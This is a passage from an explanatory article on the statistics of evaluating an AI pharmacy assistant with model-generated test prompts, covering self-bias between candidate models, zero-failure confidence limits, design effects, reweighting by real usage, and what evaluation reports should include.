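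Both sets still rank Gemini above Llama, but almost any sensible test would, because Gemini scores 83.6% on MMLU-Pro and Llama scores 25.3%. The study shows that the generated questions were somewhat too easy, but not whether they could rank models of similar strength.

### Why a high correlation says little about two close models

The 21 models in the BenchMaker study also varied widely, from small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose each model's score on the generated test differs from its score on the human-made test by a random error. If *s* is the standard deviation of the models' human-test scores and *d* is that of the errors, then

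correlation ≈ *s* / √(*s*² + *d*²)

With *s* = 20 percentage points and *d* = 5, the correlation is 0.97. For a group of similar models with *s* = 3, the correlation on the same test falls to 0.51, although the test is as accurate as before.

Suppose B is really 2 points better than A. The error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points, so the generated test would put A first about 39% of the time. If A wrote the test and gained 6 points as a result, it would come first about 71% of the time. Yet adding 6 points to one average model out of 21 lowers the overall correlation only from 0.970 to 0.968. The correlation can therefore stay high even when self-bias is large enough to reverse the comparison the pharmacy cares about.

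Results from SILENCER fit this explanation. With BenchMaker as the starting method, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.68, compared with 0.969 in the BenchMaker study. The models in the SILENCER study were mostly larger and closer in strength. SILENCER also used 50 questions per subject instead of 500, and averaged over seven generators, some of them worse than GPT-4o mini. In the BenchMaker study, cutting the questions from 500 to 125 lowered the correlation from 0.969 to 0.898, so the smaller sets probably explain part of the difference but not all of it.

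Large gaps in strength between models are easier to measure. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude test three weaker open models on translation from Bemba, the open models ranked in the same order on all three tests. A pharmacy choosing between a small, cheap model and a much stronger one may be able to tell which is better even with an imperfect test.

### Comparing A and B fairly

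For two close candidates, the pharmacy can have A, B and an unrelated model, C, each write a third of the prompts for every topic and label. Pharmacists check the labels, and a judge from another family grades the replies. The pharmacy then reports the results by writer. These figures are invented:

| Prompts written by | A correct | B correct | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 88% | +6 |
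| B | 89% | 91% | −2 |
| C | 90% | 88% | +2 |

If A and B gain equally from their own prompts, A's real lead is 2 points, the average of +6 on its own prompts and −2 on B's. Each model then gains 4 points on the prompts it wrote. A also leads by 2 points on C's prompts. Comparing both models on the same prompts is safer than removing each model's own prompts from its score, because removing them would leave A and B with different tests.

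But with about 133 prompts in each row, the margin of error on each lead is around 7 points, so this check can detect only a large self-bias. If the results are this close, the pharmacy should treat A and B as tied and choose by cost or speed, or have its pharmacists write more prompts for the situations that matter most.

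## How much a result on generated prompts can show

Suppose the pharmacy picks a model, repairs the faults it found, and runs the 400 prompts again without a failure. This result puts an upper limit on how often the assistant is likely to fail on prompts of this kind, but it doesn't prove that the assistant never fails. The limit depends on how many of the 400 prompts are independent. To apply the limit to customers' questions, the pharmacy also has to know how often customers ask each kind.

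### The limit after zero failures

If the assistant fails on a share *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true failure rate of 2%, it would pass all 400 prompts only about three times in 10,000. At a rate of 0.1%, it would pass them all 67% of the time. Passing all 400 is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 2% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

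The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 400 prompts the limit is 0.75%. If customers sent 1,000 such messages a day, the assistant could still fail seven times a day.

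*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report an operation with no complications. The rule works well for *n* above 30, but below that the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, also applies the rule to subgroups of patients, and the pharmacy can do the same with topics. If the set has only eight "refer" prompts about insulin and the assistant passes them all, its failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 31% by the exact limit.

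The limit covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge detects 80% of failures, the limit for 400 prompts rises to 3 / (0.8 × 400), or 0.94%.

### Why 400 prompts may count as 108

Suppose the generator wrote ten variants of each of 40 scenarios. As with Bloom's variations, results within a scenario tend to agree, so the set provides less information than 400 independent prompts would. Some sets are grouped this way on purpose. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses five paraphrases of every starting prompt to test whether a model treats them alike. Other sets become grouped by accident, because near-copies got past the filter or the generator kept repeating situations.

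As with Bloom's groups, the correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. This divisor, called the design effect, is the variance of the average score divided by the variance that the same number of independent prompts would give. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 400 prompts then count as 400 / 3.7, or about 108, independent prompts, and the limit after zero failures rises from 0.75% to 2.8%.

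A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on several public tests, with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258.

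| Test | Results | Groups | Design effect | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | about 710 |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 prompts | 5.9 | 407 |

Even a weak correlation between items in the same group matters when the groups are large. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical conversations, has 48 items for each medical question, so a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 3.35.

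Writing more variants soon stops helping. If the pharmacy wrote 100 variants of each of its 40 scenarios, its 4,000 prompts would count as only about 130 independent ones, and the effective size could never exceed 40 / 0.3, or about 133, however many variants it added. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports the same ceiling for repeated judgements. On one dataset, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave less information than two independent ratings. Adding scenarios helps much more. If the 400 prompts were five variants of each of 80 scenarios, they would count as about 182 independent prompts.

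The pharmacy also can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. It could use the correlation from an earlier version of the assistant that did fail sometimes, or from a copy with planted faults. The most cautious choice is to count each scenario once, which raises the limit to about 7%.

Putting the effective size into the 3/*n* rule is a shortcut. The CDC report *Health, United States* uses effective sizes in a similar way and describes the resulting intervals as generally conservative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the shortcut a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. For the pharmacy's set, that model gives a limit of about 1.7%. The two methods correct by different amounts, but both limits are more than twice the 0.75% for independent prompts.

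When a test collects several responses to each prompt, a count of the prompts that drew any bad response lets readers estimate the share of prompts that sometimes cause a failure, but not the share of responses that are failures, which is what users experience. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which said that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. The team had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report didn't say how many of those were bad.

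### How far a clean result should change an opinion

The 3/*n* rule gives a limit on the failure rate. Kaur instead calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possibilities: that the model has an elevated failure rate *p*, or that it has an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. A clean run multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

To reduce those odds to a fraction *τ* of what they were, an evaluator needs

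*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

The next table shows how many independent prompts this takes if the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated failure rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The right standard depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose launching an unsafe assistant would cost the pharmacy ten times as much as a needless delay, and the pharmacy initially considers the assistant equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should then launch only after testing cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe to a tenth. At a 1% failure rate, that takes 458 independent prompts. The pharmacy's 400 prompts count as only 108 independent ones, which cut the odds by less than half.

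A test can't distinguish between two low failure rates if a model with either rate would probably produce a clean run. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean run, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. For a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on that many prompts could not halve the odds that a model fails at that rate rather than at half that rate. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare. A generator could write a million prompts cheaply, but it would run out of new situations long before it had written a million independent ones.

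Replaying real conversations has the same limitation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards.

Prompts that cause more failures can make a smaller test informative, but only if they separate safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the pharmacy's assistant, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 / 0.9). If the attack instead works on 85% of safe models, the odds fall only to two-thirds of what they were (0.1 / 0.15). If it works on 90% of both, neither a success nor a failure changes the odds. A high attack success rate therefore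 doesn't prove that a test is good, because a prompt might be so ambiguous that even a good assistant gets it wrong.

Kaur recommends measuring how often an attack succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. The pharmacy can use its copies with planted faults for this, but it also needs results from an assistant that its pharmacists consider acceptable. If the generator revises each message after seeing the assistant's last reply, the series counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages.

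Kaur concludes that, at a 1% failure rate with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This needs care because both results favour the safer possibility: a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times. The calculation does not justify ignoring a failure. As Kaur also notes, a failure that the evaluator can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, and no number of clean results can rule that out.

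Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. An evaluator who tests each model on a separate sample needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If both models receive the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each prompt. This halves the variance of the estimated difference when the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

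### From test prompts to customers' messages

These calculations apply to messages like the ones in the test set. If the assistant fails only on a kind of message that the set lacks, it can pass every test prompt and still fail often in use.

Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The average similarities were 0.18 and 0.057 on a measure based on words, and 0.19 and 0.055 on one based on embeddings.

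According to Kaur, this shows only that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. It doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The paper also gives no figure for how similar the real queries are to one another. Prompts about one subject would probably resemble one another more than they resemble conversations on all subjects.

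### Reweighting by real use

When the test set has the right categories in the wrong proportions, as in the pharmacy's first example, the evaluator can weight each category's result by its share of real messages. Suppose the assistant now fails on 2% of routine questions and 10% of risky ones, and the set has 200 of each. The failure rate on the set is 6%, but if 90% of customers' questions are routine and 10% are risky, the expected rate for customers is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%.

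If the pharmacy doesn't know the split between routine and risky questions, it can calculate the failure rate for several possible splits, as with a detector's precision. The expected rate is 2.4% if 5% of questions are risky and 3.6% if 20% are. Sampling error matters more here than uncertainty about the split. With 200 independent prompts in each category, the margin on the 2.8% estimate is about 1.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the routine questions because they have nine times the weight, so the pharmacy should add routine prompts to estimate the everyday failure rate more precisely.

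*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the method to published results. For each category, it multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse by the category's share of WildChat messages. GPT-4o refused about half of the requests both for sexual content and for violence or extremism. But sexual content made up 5.9% of WildChat messages, which gives an estimated 3.0 failures per 100 messages, while violence and extremism made up 0.8%, which gives about 0.4.

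This adjustment preserves the ranking of models within a category but not when the categories are added together, although the paper says that it preserves the ranking. Across the four categories in the paper's example, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B refused 83%. After weighting, Claude has about 2.0 failures per 100 messages and Llama about 1.4, because Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content. The paper presents these figures as an illustration, not a precise estimate of risk.

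Reweighting doesn't correct for test prompts that are harder or easier than real messages in the same category, and OpenAI's figures show how large such differences can be. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on a set of difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0%, while the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, four successive models had no failures on the difficult prompts, so any reweighting would still give a rate of zero, but their rates in real traffic ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

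If a test set has no prompts in a category, it can't be used to estimate the failure rate there. Suppose 5% of customers ask about herbal remedies, the set contains no such questions, and the weighted failure rate on everything else is 2.8%. The overall rate could be as low as about 2.7% (0.95 × 2.8%) if the assistant fails on none of the herbal questions, or as high as 7.7% if it fails on all of them. Leaving the category out of the calculation would mean assuming that the assistant handles herbal questions as well as the rest. The pharmacy has to either write some prompts about herbal remedies or say that it didn't test the subject.

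Weights can also correct for filtering. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a model rewrote existing test questions in different styles, and some rewrites failed a check. The pass rate varied with the difficulty of the question, so the remaining set could contain too many easy ones. The researchers grouped the questions by how well all the models did on the originals, then gave each group the weight it had in the original set. The pharmacy could do the same for risks that customers mention in passing, if its log shows how many prompts the filter removed. This assumes the remaining prompts are as hard as the removed ones.

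The judge may also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the judge's error rates separately for each category before combining the failure rates.

### What to report

Evaluators often leave out the details that these calculations need. In a preliminary review of nine reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports said how strongly the results were correlated. The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* asks for the source of the prompts, any validation of synthetic ones, the sampling settings and the version of the judge.

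A report on a generated set should cover at least the points below. The pharmacy's entries are invented.

| Point | Example from the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Generator | Exact model name, version and dates of use, with a count of any handwritten prompts |
| Template | Full text, including the topic list and examples |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, five prompts per request |
| Refusals | 41 of the 612 prompts requested, including 33 about overdoses |
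| Discards | 171 prompts, with the reason and category for each |
| Label checks | Two pharmacists labelled all 400 prompts separately and disagreed on 22 |
| Effective size | 40 scenarios with ten variants each, counted as 108 at an assumed correlation of 0.3 |
| Overlap | Generator, target and judge come from three different developers |

The report should also specify the assistant's version and instructions, the number of replies per prompt, and the number of failures in each category. The pharmacy could then write: "The assistant had no failures on 400 generated prompts based on 40 scenarios. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on prompts like these is below about 2.8%. We did not test questions about herbal remedies."
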